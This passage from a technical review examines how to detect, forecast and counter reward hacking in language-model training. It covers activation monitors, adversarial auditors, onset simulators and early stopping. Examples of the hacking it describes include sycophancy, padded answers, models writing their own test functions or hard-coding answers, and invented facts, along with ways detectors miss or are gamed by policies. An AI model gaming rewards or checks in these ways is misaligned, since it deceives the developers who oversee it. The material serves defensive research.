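Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that it treats all isolated responses as one cluster, because DBSCAN gives them the same label. If these responses lie on opposite sides of the ordinary ones, the centre of their cluster may fall in the middle, and the CSI will miss them.

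### Testing each response for unusual distance

A later version by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tests responses one at a time. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the reference model's responses normally vary in each direction:

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

Here $s$ is the response's short list, $\mu$ is the average list for the reference model's responses, and $\Sigma$ records how the entries vary together. If one entry usually varies by about 10 and another by about 0.1, a shift of 1 is normal for the first but extreme for the second.

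If the reference model's lists follow a normal distribution, statistical theory gives the probability of a distance at least this large. The program flags a response when that probability is below 1%. When each list has 128 entries, $D^2$ averages 128 for the reference model's responses, and the program flags any response with a $D^2$ above about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the program flags.

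In theory, the test flags 1% of the reference model's own responses. The real rate may be higher, because the researchers remove the most unusual of those responses to make the rest fit a normal distribution better. This makes the estimated spread too small, so ordinary responses can look more unusual than they are.

The researchers tested MOP on policies from four model families. When they trained on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the reference model also declined late in training. On Llama 2, Mahalanobis distance separated the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked from the others, but the groups overlapped heavily with Euclidean (straight-line) distance. This weakens the case for the CSI, an older index that uses Euclidean distance.

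Developers would have to train an InfoRM model to use either measure, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. If they also use InfoRM as the reward, the detector and the reward share mistakes. Late in training, GPT-4's ratings of InfoRM-trained policies fell somewhat on prompts about harmful requests, although Miao and colleagues describe MOP as low throughout.

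### Training an auditor against a hacker

A classifier can also learn to recognise exploits from examples. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, obtain the examples from a competition between two networks. The Hacker is a policy that tries to earn high rewards from a frozen reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's last hidden representation and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

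$$R+\lambda\log A$$

with a KL penalty, where $R$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the cost of being caught. With $\lambda$ at 1, the Hacker loses 0.1 points if the Auditor's estimate is 0.9 and 4.6 points if it is 0.01. It therefore looks for exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on them. A store of past exploits helps the Auditor to keep recognising old tricks.

The Auditor's examples of good responses are the ones people preferred in the original comparisons, after a check against known answers or other measures suited to the task. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may also be good, so the researchers use a formula to choose which ones count as exploits:

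$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's reward, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, both in the reward model's representation. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, $G$ is 2, and $S$ is 0.2 when $C$ is 0.9 but 1.8 when $C$ is 0.1. Responses with a high $S$ become examples of exploits. The formula could mislabel an excellent answer as an exploit if it differs from the preferred one in an unusual way.

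After the competition, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward $R\times A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is. If $\gamma$ is 1, a response with an original reward of 4 and an $A$ of 0.1 receives a reward of 0.4. But if the original reward is −4, the formula raises it to −0.4, which helps the suspicious response. Developers would therefore need to shift all the rewards above zero first.

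Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of exploit: dropping a correct answer when the user objects, writing long summaries, and gaming visible unit tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
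| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker as the Auditor, so the last two rows suggest that the Auditor adds something beyond better training data. False alarms don't seem to have done much harm. In the sycophancy test, the helpfulness score rose from 44.8 before reinforcement learning to 78.6 with the Auditor, close to the 79.2 from ordinary PPO. An Auditor that suppressed many good responses would probably have prevented most of that gain. These results measure the policy after training, so they don't show what share of exploits the Auditor caught.

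The researchers also report that detection carries over between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game code became 22.5% more sycophantic without being rewarded for it, and an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress other kinds. But the Auditor relies on one reward model's representations, so a developer who changes the reward model would probably have to repeat the competition between Hacker and Auditor.

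This method could give the earliest warning, because the competition happens before the main training run. A developer can see what exploits the Hacker finds, then score every response from the first step of the main run. The method requires an extra reinforcement learning run for the Hacker.

### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

Reading the policy itself avoids the need for a special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compare the hidden representation that enters a layer with the one that leaves it. They define a representation's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, written $\lVert h\rVert_1$. It has nothing to do with electricity. The energy loss of layer $\ell$ is

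$$\Delta E_\ell=\lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{in}}\rVert_1-\lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{out}}\rVert_1$$

If the list (2, −3, 1) enters a layer and (1, −1, 0.5) leaves it, the energy falls from 6 to 2.5, so the energy loss is 3.5. The researchers average this loss over all the tokens in a response. The average describes the model at only one moment, so to see the effect of training, they compare it with the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

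In four models trained with learned reward models, for dialogue and for summarisation, energy loss in the last layer rose gradually during training. It rose more for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked than for the others. People agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's labels. Other layers showed less consistent patterns across models.

Energy loss rises gradually, even while the policy is improving, so it is hard to decide what level should trigger an alarm. The researchers associate only an "excessive" increase with reward hacking and don't define a threshold. Typical values also differ between models, so a developer would have to choose a threshold for each one.

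The researchers' proposed explanation is that high energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt. For example, a policy might learn to give the same cautious reply to every prompt. The researchers measured how much more predictable each response became when a model was given the prompt, and found that responses with very high energy loss depended less on the prompt.

Their theorem gives weaker support. It sets an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt and response:

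$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell+\alpha_\ell)^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a constant, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. That makes $\alpha_\ell$ the negative of the average energy loss, so the expectation is the variance of energy loss. An increase in average energy loss therefore doesn't by itself lower the limit. For example, if training raises the energy losses of two responses from 3 and 5 to 13 and 15, the variance stays at 1.

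Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies only below a threshold, which they define as the average energy loss, and that above it the limit rises with energy loss. Hacked responses have unusually high energy loss, so the theory covers them least well. They also link energy loss to lower entropy in the policy's output, so a rise in energy loss could be a sign of mode collapse instead of reward hacking.

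Energy loss still requires the least extra computation of these signals, because the policy computes both lists anyway and the developer only has to add up their absolute values. It is therefore also easy to add as a penalty during training, as the researchers did, but a low value is then less informative because training has pushed the policy to keep it low.

### Scoring each token as the policy writes

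The detectors described so far score finished responses. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that can follow a response while the model is writing it. Their models learned to hack through fine-tuning on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit the way a task is scored, rather than by exploiting a learned reward model.

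They made two versions each of a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model, using LoRA. One version trained on ordinary instructions and the other on hacking examples. For each model, the monitor works as follows:

1. It records the hidden representation of every token in the last four layers.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each representation as a list of 8,000 numbers, most of them zero. The autoencoder has learned to do this in a way that lets it reconstruct the original, and the entries that aren't zero often correspond to recognisable features.
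3. The monitor compresses this list and passes it to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the token came from the hacking version.
4. It averages these probabilities over the tokens and the four layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

The researchers then tested the monitor on new versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets. GPT-4o judged which answers were hacks. The table gives the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when the monitor and GPT-4o agree completely.

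| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The first row suggests that the monitor raised no false alarms on ordinary models. The other rows are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89. Several scores in the table are no better than that. Separate false-alarm rates for the mixed models would show whether the monitor can distinguish hacks from their other answers.

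The scores in the table also don't show that the monitor gives an early warning. They come from answers without written reasoning, where the monitor averages over the whole answer, and by then a judge could read the same answer. When the model reasons first, the monitor averages over the reasoning and can produce a score before the final answer appears.

How early the signal appears depends on the model. In Llama it was strongest near the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon the timing depended on the share of hacking examples. Averaging can hide an early signal. If the probability is 0.9 for the first 64 tokens and 0.3 for the next 192, the average is 0.45, and the monitor doesn't flag the response. An alarm based on the first 64 tokens would flag it, but on less evidence.

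These findings concern timing within a single response. Wilhelm and colleagues tested finished models rather than following a training run, so their results don't show how soon the monitor would detect reward hacking after it begins during training.

### Reward hacking or unfamiliar text?

A detector can appear to work only because hacked responses happen to differ from earlier ones. Such a detector will raise false alarms when a policy learns something new and useful, and it will miss exploits that resemble earlier responses.

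InfoRM's measures are the most vulnerable to this problem, because they measure distance from the reference model's responses. In the InfoRM tests, the policy's responses that GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the reference model's, so training alone did not make every response an outlier. But the hacks in those tests were conspicuous, such as refusals of harmless requests and repetitive text. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so if a policy goes from agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time to 60%, each response may still resemble something the reference model would have written, and MOP may not rise at all.

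The Auditor has a similar weakness. Its good examples come from the preference dataset and its bad ones come from the Hacker, so it could partly learn to recognise the Hacker's style. The large gain in helpfulness required the policy to change a great deal, which is evidence that the Auditor did more than reject unfamiliar text.

The token monitor's training labels count every token from the hacking version of the model as hacking, even an ordinary word such as "the". If the two training datasets differ in length, tone or subject as well as in honesty, the classifier may detect those differences too. The mixed versions don't solve this problem, because they were trained on the same two datasets. The monitor's agreement with GPT-4o shows that its score is related to hacking, but not which features explain the relationship. Each model family also needed its own autoencoders and classifiers,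 so the results don't show that one model's monitor would work on another.

Developers could test any of these detectors on two policies. They could train the first to write every answer as a letter, and confirm that the answers are as good as before. They could train the second to exploit a known mistake in the reward while keeping its usual style. A detector of reward hacking should raise an alarm for the second policy but not the first.

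### Would an independent judge do as well?

An independent judge needs only the text of a response, not a special reward model or access to the policy's activations, and developers can keep using the same judge after changing either network. An internal detector therefore needs some advantage over the judge, such as lower running costs, earlier warnings or the ability to catch exploits that the judge misses.

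The published tests provide little evidence about the last of these. In the studies of InfoRM, energy loss and the token monitor, GPT-4 or GPT-4o judged which responses were hacked. If a detector flagged a real exploit that the judge had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm, so a detector could do no better than match the judge.

Beigi and colleagues relied less on a judge, because some of their measures used known answers or held-out unit tests. The Auditor reduced exploits more than any other training method they tested. But none of the other methods used an independent judge to lower the reward of suspicious responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked just as well.

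To compare an internal detector fairly with an independent judge, researchers could plant a known bias in a reward model, as CHERRL does with judges, and run both on the trained policy's responses. They could set both to raise false alarms on 1% of responses from a healthy run, then compare how many exploits each caught and at which training step. Repeating the test with a bias that the judge shares would show whether the reward model's or policy's activations reveal exploits that the judge misses.

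## Can reward hacking be predicted before a training run?

Most of the detectors described so far work only once training has begun, when a developer may already have spent much of the computing budget. A forecast before training would leave time to change the reward model, the order of the prompts or the learning rate. To make one, developers can test the reward model alone, approximate the run with best-of-n sampling, or simulate it using data from smaller runs. The experiments that forecast when hacking will take over used coding tests and planted rewards instead of reward models trained on human preferences.

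### Testing the reward model alone

The easiest check is to count how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to measure this. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good response and three worse ones, and it passes if the good one gets the highest score. Guessing would pass 25% of the time. The researchers found that accuracy on the benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. It predicted PPO results less well, because a reward model with a high score could still give poor results if its base model differed from the policy's.

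A reward model's accuracy is also a weak predictor of what happens late in training. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, the more accurate reward model led to the worse final policy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy often gave their highest scores to different responses.

A benchmark counts every comparison equally, whereas training favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly, except that it gives its top scores to one kind of bad response that makes up 0.5% of the reference model's output. Only about 1% of randomly chosen pairs contain such a response, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99%. Best-of-500 sampling would still choose a bad response for 92% of prompts. A fixed benchmark also can't include responses that the policy hasn't yet learned to write.

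### Rehearsing with best-of-n

Best-of-n shows which responses a reward model favours without any training. The developer samples, say, 1,000 responses to each prompt from the reference model and scores them all. That one set gives the results for every smaller $n$. If the developer ranks the $N$ responses from the lowest score to the highest, the chance that the response in position $i$ would win among $n$ drawn at random is

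$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With 1,000 responses and $n$ = 100, the top response has a 10% chance of being selected and the next one has a 9% chance. Multiplying each response's length by its chance of being selected and adding the results gives the expected length of a best-of-100 answer. The same calculation works for the number of lists, the share of answers that agree with a mistaken user, or an independent judge's rating. If expected length grows from 150 words at $n$ = 1 to 400 at $n$ = 100 while the judge's rating stays flat, the reward model probably overrates length, and a policy trained on it is likely to pad its answers.

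The rehearsal can only select from responses that the reference model already gives. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses has a 1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, but a long reinforcement learning run could find it and make it common.

Best-of-n can also wrongly predict whether a problem will get better or worse. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, best-of-n reduced some forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some. Nor does best-of-n help predict mode collapse, because Kirk and colleagues found that it can preserve variety where PPO reduces it.

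### How often the model hacks at the start

A developer who already knows of an exploit can measure how often the untrained policy uses it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how well this starting rate predicts the speed of hacking. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. They repeated the experiment with six words:

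| Rewarded word | Responses containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that started out more common spread sooner, but rare words spread too. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear only about once every five steps, with 128 responses per step, and training could not reinforce it until it appeared. By the time the run ended at step 100, it was in 47.7% of responses.

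The starting rate mattered so much here partly because little else differed between the runs. In other experiments, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the secret word "silver" the same but changed how it scored the visible task, which was to write a short text that met a list of requirements. When the model earned credit only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, "silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps. With seven requirements and partial credit for each, it took 77 steps. The researchers explain the difference as competition between the two sources of reward. If every response earns the same on the visible task, only the secret word separates a high reward from a low one.

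The same reasoning explains why an extra rule backfired. The researchers banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the ban made the visible task harder, and the model turned to the secret word even more readily. The experiments are small, with only one figure reported for each setting, so a difference of a few steps means little.

For exploits too rare to measure by ordinary sampling, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has considered importance sampling. The developer samples from another model that hacks more often, and weights each hack by how much less likely the policy is to write it. If the policy is a ten-thousandth as likely as the other model to write a particular hack, it counts as a ten-thousandth of a hack. If the estimated rate is one in a trillion and the run will produce a million responses, the policy is very unlikely to come across the hack. But a program can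 cheat in a huge number of ways, and the other model may never write the hacks that the policy would find. The rate can also rise during the run, as the policy learns related behaviour.

### Forecasting the onset of hacking

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast the hacking onset, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts (responses sampled during training) show reward hacking. The forecast depends on the whole training recipe: the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. It gives a range of likely steps because repeating the same recipe can lead to quite different onsets.

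The researchers trained Qwen models with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems, using an automatic check as the reward. Each of the two training environments had a different loophole. In the main environment, the prompt mentioned that a function, run_tests(), would evaluate the solution, but did not show it. A model could write its own run_tests() and earn full reward by passing that instead of the real tests. In the other environment, a model could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, for instance by hard-coding their answers.

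A program classified every rollout as correct, hacking or other. In the main environment, it counted a rollout as hacking if the model had written a bad test function, even if the solution was right. An onset at step 100 therefore doesn't mean that half of the solutions were wrong by then.

A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset. One possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Compiling earns 0.5 points, and passing the real tests or exploiting the loophole earns another 3. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 is a successful hack. If the other 15 compile but fail, the hack has an advantage of 3.87, and training strongly reinforces it. If the other 15 are correct, all 16 earn the same reward and the hack has no advantage. The hacking rate is one in 16 in both cases, so how strongly training reinforces hacking depends heavily on which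 prompts the hacks occur on.

The number of rollouts per prompt also matters. A hack with a 1% chance per rollout has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts and a 47% chance in 64. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier.

These findings are compatible with Prime Intellect's. The forest stories show that a more common exploit spreads sooner when other conditions are nearly the same. However, other conditions can outweigh the starting rate, as the "silver" experiments and SimHack show. *Physics of RL* makes a related point with a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking, meaning that a policy reasons about what will earn reward. In this model, reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough.

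### How the simulator works

SimHack does not model the network's parameters. For every training prompt, it keeps the probabilities of a correct, hacking or other rollout, and it updates them as follows:

1. It sets the starting probabilities from responses that the real policy gives before training.
2. At each simulated step, it takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws the planned number of rollouts at random from their probabilities.
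3. It gives each rollout an advantage by comparing its reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It uses these advantages to change the probabilities for all prompts, including those that were absent from the step.

The changes apply to log-odds measured against the "other" group. Suppose a prompt starts at 20% correct, 2% hacking and 78% other. Adding 1 to the log-odds of hacking raises its share to 5.3%, and adding 4 raises it to 53%. Leaving out a smoothing term, the total change $\Delta$ in a prompt's log-odds follows

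$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta A_t)\,\Delta_t+\eta\,b_t$$

Here $\eta$ reflects the learning rate, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and $b_t$ adds new ones. $A_t$ and $b_t$ both depend on the rollouts drawn at that step. SimHack learns from real runs how strongly success on each prompt affects every other prompt, so it can represent a trick that starts on one problem and spreads to hundreds.

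Some prompts have much more influence than others. In the environment with visible examples, one of the most influential was a problem about colouring a grid. The hack returned fixed numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. At first, such blatant cheating was much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually became the dominant behaviour.

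### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all trained with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, simulating each recipe 100 times. To check the forecasts, they trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used both SimHack's median and the median of one half to predict the median onset of the other. The table gives the average errors.

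| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, new to the simulator | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order used in the small runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts with most hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts with most hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
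| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.67 for five real runs.

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe because five runs are a small sample from a very variable process. The half used for checking is just as small, so even a forecast of the true median would have an average error of about 17%, assuming the two halves' medians vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution. SimHack's 11.3% is therefore probably partly due to luck. The zero errors for the lower learning rate also reduce both averages. They most likely mean that hacking never reached half of the rollouts, since the researchers then recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average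 error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

A cautious developer might care less about the median than about the step that 80% of runs pass before hacking takes over. SimHack had almost no advantage on that measure, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3% for five real runs. This loss penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early.

The ten small runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each. The researchers don't report the GPU time for estimating the starting probabilities, which took 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total. That is 17 times as many responses as an average training run produced, although sampling takes less compute than training. A developer has to estimate these probabilities only once for each starting model, so the method saves the most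 compute when there are many training recipes to compare.

### Choosing a safer order for the prompts

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to screen prompt orders they had designed to delay hacking, then trained with the four most promising. The onset of hacking came after 96.6% more training steps on average than with four simpler orders. Before the onset, the share of correct solutions without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

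The comparison may overstate the simulator's benefit, because two of the simpler orders led to early hacking. One put the prompts with the most hacking first, and the other put the easiest first. The researchers suggest that starting with easy prompts leaves the hard ones for later, when few correct solutions are left to compete with hacks. The gain over a random order alone could therefore be smaller than 96.6%. The researchers also did not train with the designs that SimHack had rejected, so some of the gain may come from their own ideas about good orders. Still, across all eight orders, the forecast and actual onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79, which is useful for deciding what to try.

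A later onset gives a developer more training before hacking dominates, but the loophole is still there.

### Where such forecasts may fail

SimHack needs a program that can recognise the hack, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody has thought of. It also needs runs on the same prompts, because its influence estimates are specific to each prompt. A developer can reorder the prompts or use a larger model and still get a forecast, but SimHack can't forecast the effect of new prompts.

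All the runs used Qwen3 models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found in fine-tuning experiments that hacking spread from one coding problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Qwen3 models. A simulator fitted to Qwen runs could therefore underestimate how quickly hacking spreads in another model family.

The onset also comes late, since half of the rollouts are already hacks by then. A developer who wants to stop training when 5% are hacks would need a forecast for that threshold, but Deng and colleagues tested only 50%.

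Reward hacking would be even harder to forecast in RLHF. Unlike a unit test, which gives full reward to every program that passes, a reward model gives each response a slightly different score, and a response can be padded or flattering to any degree. The simulator can use other groups, such as "good", "padded" and "other", but a judge would have to sort the responses, and its mistakes would affect the forecast.

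### Explaining which traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also change traits that nobody meant to reward. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a framework for measuring why this happens. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it in experiments with several training pipelines and models. Their stated aim is to explain changes in traits so that developers can address the cause, but knowing the cause is not enough to predict the step at which hacking will take over.

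Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for the same kind of change, which they recovered from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's share of responses is then

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$$

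Suppose 20% of responses agree with the user, and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely, so $\omega$ is 1.1 for those responses. The average of $\omega$ is always 1, so its covariance with agreement is $0.2\times1.1-0.2$, or 0.02, and agreement rises to 22%. A trait can spread this way without earning any reward itself, if it tends to occur in responses that training makes more likely for other reasons.

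The researchers tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. During training, agreeing with the suggestion had earned reward more often than random guessing, which is right only 25% of the time with four options. The sum of the covariances from each step closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy.

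That match is an explanation after the fact, because a developer can calculate $\omega$ only once the step has happened. To forecast, the developer has to estimate $\omega$ in advance, for example by assuming that training reaches the best policy under the RLHF objective. Then $\omega$ is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and the covariance becomes Shapira and colleagues' formula for how much a feature spreads. The developer can estimate this covariance by scoring the reference model's responses, and so predict whether padding or agreement should become more common by the end of training, but not how many steps that will take.

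## What happens when training is changed in response to an alarm?

Once an alarm goes off, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the reward model, penalise or discard the rollouts that a monitor flags, or confine what the policy learns from them to parameters that can be deleted later. Each response has a drawback, and most also make the alarm less useful.

| Response | Main cost | What happens to the alarm |
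|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Later training is lost, and the reward model keeps its mistakes | It has helped to choose the checkpoint, so it can't also give an unbiased verdict on it |
| Retrain the reward model | New comparisons and another reinforcement learning run | It stays independent, unless the same evaluator labels the new comparisons |
| Penalise flagged rollouts | A check on every rollout, and false alarms that punish good responses | The policy earns more by not being flagged |
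| Discard flagged rollouts | Less training data | Training can still reinforce the hacks that it misses |
| Isolate what flagged rollouts teach | Extra parameters, and usually some training on tasks that can't be hacked | It doesn't affect the reward |

### Stopping and going back

Stopping the run needs the least extra work. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that cloud platforms training models for many customers could use to do this automatically. The platform regularly tests each policy on an evaluation that training doesn't use. If the score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to another job.

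The researchers tested EvalStop in a simulator, without training any language models. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others, it rose until the end. EvalStop stopped 99.3% of the declining runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were declining. The share of GPU time spent training past peak quality fell from 34.5% to 26.9%.

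The paper's false-alarm rate of 1.5% for EvalStop probably understates the rate for RLHF, because it seems to count healthy jobs of every kind. A rule that stops every RLHF run has a false-alarm rate of only 64.5% on the same measure, even though it stops every healthy RLHF run. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

EvalStop saved more computing time when tests were more frequent. It saved 24% of the planned time with a test after every 5% of a run, 10% at the default interval of 15%, and less than 1% at 30%. Noise in the evaluation made it miss more declining runs. It caught 88.9% of them when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 69.6% at 0.12.

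Real runs could be harder to judge than simulated ones, because many healthy runs level off before the end. If ten scores in a row differ only by random noise, there is a 77% chance that the score falls twice in a row at some point. Stopping a run that has leveled off does little harm unless it would have improved again later. The simulated evaluation also measures true quality with only random error, whereas a real evaluator may share the reward model's biases and miss the decline.

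Some evidence from real training comes from Miao and colleagues, who used their outlier measure, MOP, to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an ordinary reward model. Stopping improved the results substantially, according to GPT-4's ratings. The resulting policy also did better than one trained with a KL penalty, which can act like early stopping.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can undo both mode collapse and reward hacking. But the reward model still overrates the same responses, so a policy that resumes training on it will probably learn the same exploit again. The policy's responses will also become less varied again unless the developer adopts a method that preserves variety.

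### Retraining the reward model

In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much this helps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in place of human labellers.

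In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The best reward models were trained on the comparisons from every round, not just the latest. Pooling the comparisons requires more computation. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000, and the four models together process 10,000 instead of 4,000. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their scores, was no better than using the newest model. By the fourth round, however, combining the scores of larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

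The starting policy mattered too. Returning to the supervised fine-tuned model at the start of every round was the most reliable method, though it discards all earlier reinforcement learning. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. They attribute this partly to lost entropy: a better reward model can't reinforce good responses that the policy no longer gives. Starting from a blend of the old and new parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the most damaged runs didn't recover. A developer whose alarm goes off late should therefore return to an earlier policy before training on the new reward model.

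Fresh comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses, but not biases that annotators bring to every round. This experiment couldn't reveal such biases, because the gold model both labelled the comparisons and measured the results.

### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

A developer can also act on individual rollouts without changing the reward model. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, ten times for each setting. None of the environments used a reward model trained on human comparisons.

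- **Coding:** an automatic check rewarded correct programs, with the same loophole as SimHack's main environment, where the model could supply its own tests.
- **Medical chat:** patients suggested a diagnosis, which was right half the time. A language-model judge gave one point for agreeing with a physician's answer, and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient.
- **Biographies:** the reward combined the number of checkable facts, which counted double, with their accuracy and the quality of the writing. The model learned to invent facts, and the share that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%.

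The study used two monitors, a probe and a judge. The probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, was trained on data from outside the environments. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was given instructions that described reward hacking in general but not the loophole.

Penalising a rollout and discarding it have different effects under GRPO. Suppose a group of four coding rollouts contains one hack, one correct solution and two failures. The hack and the correct solution each earn 3.5, the failures earn 0.5, and the penalty is 3. These are the advantages:

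| Rollout | No intervention | Hack penalised | Hack discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | +1.00 | −0.58 | No update |
| Correct solution | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Each failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

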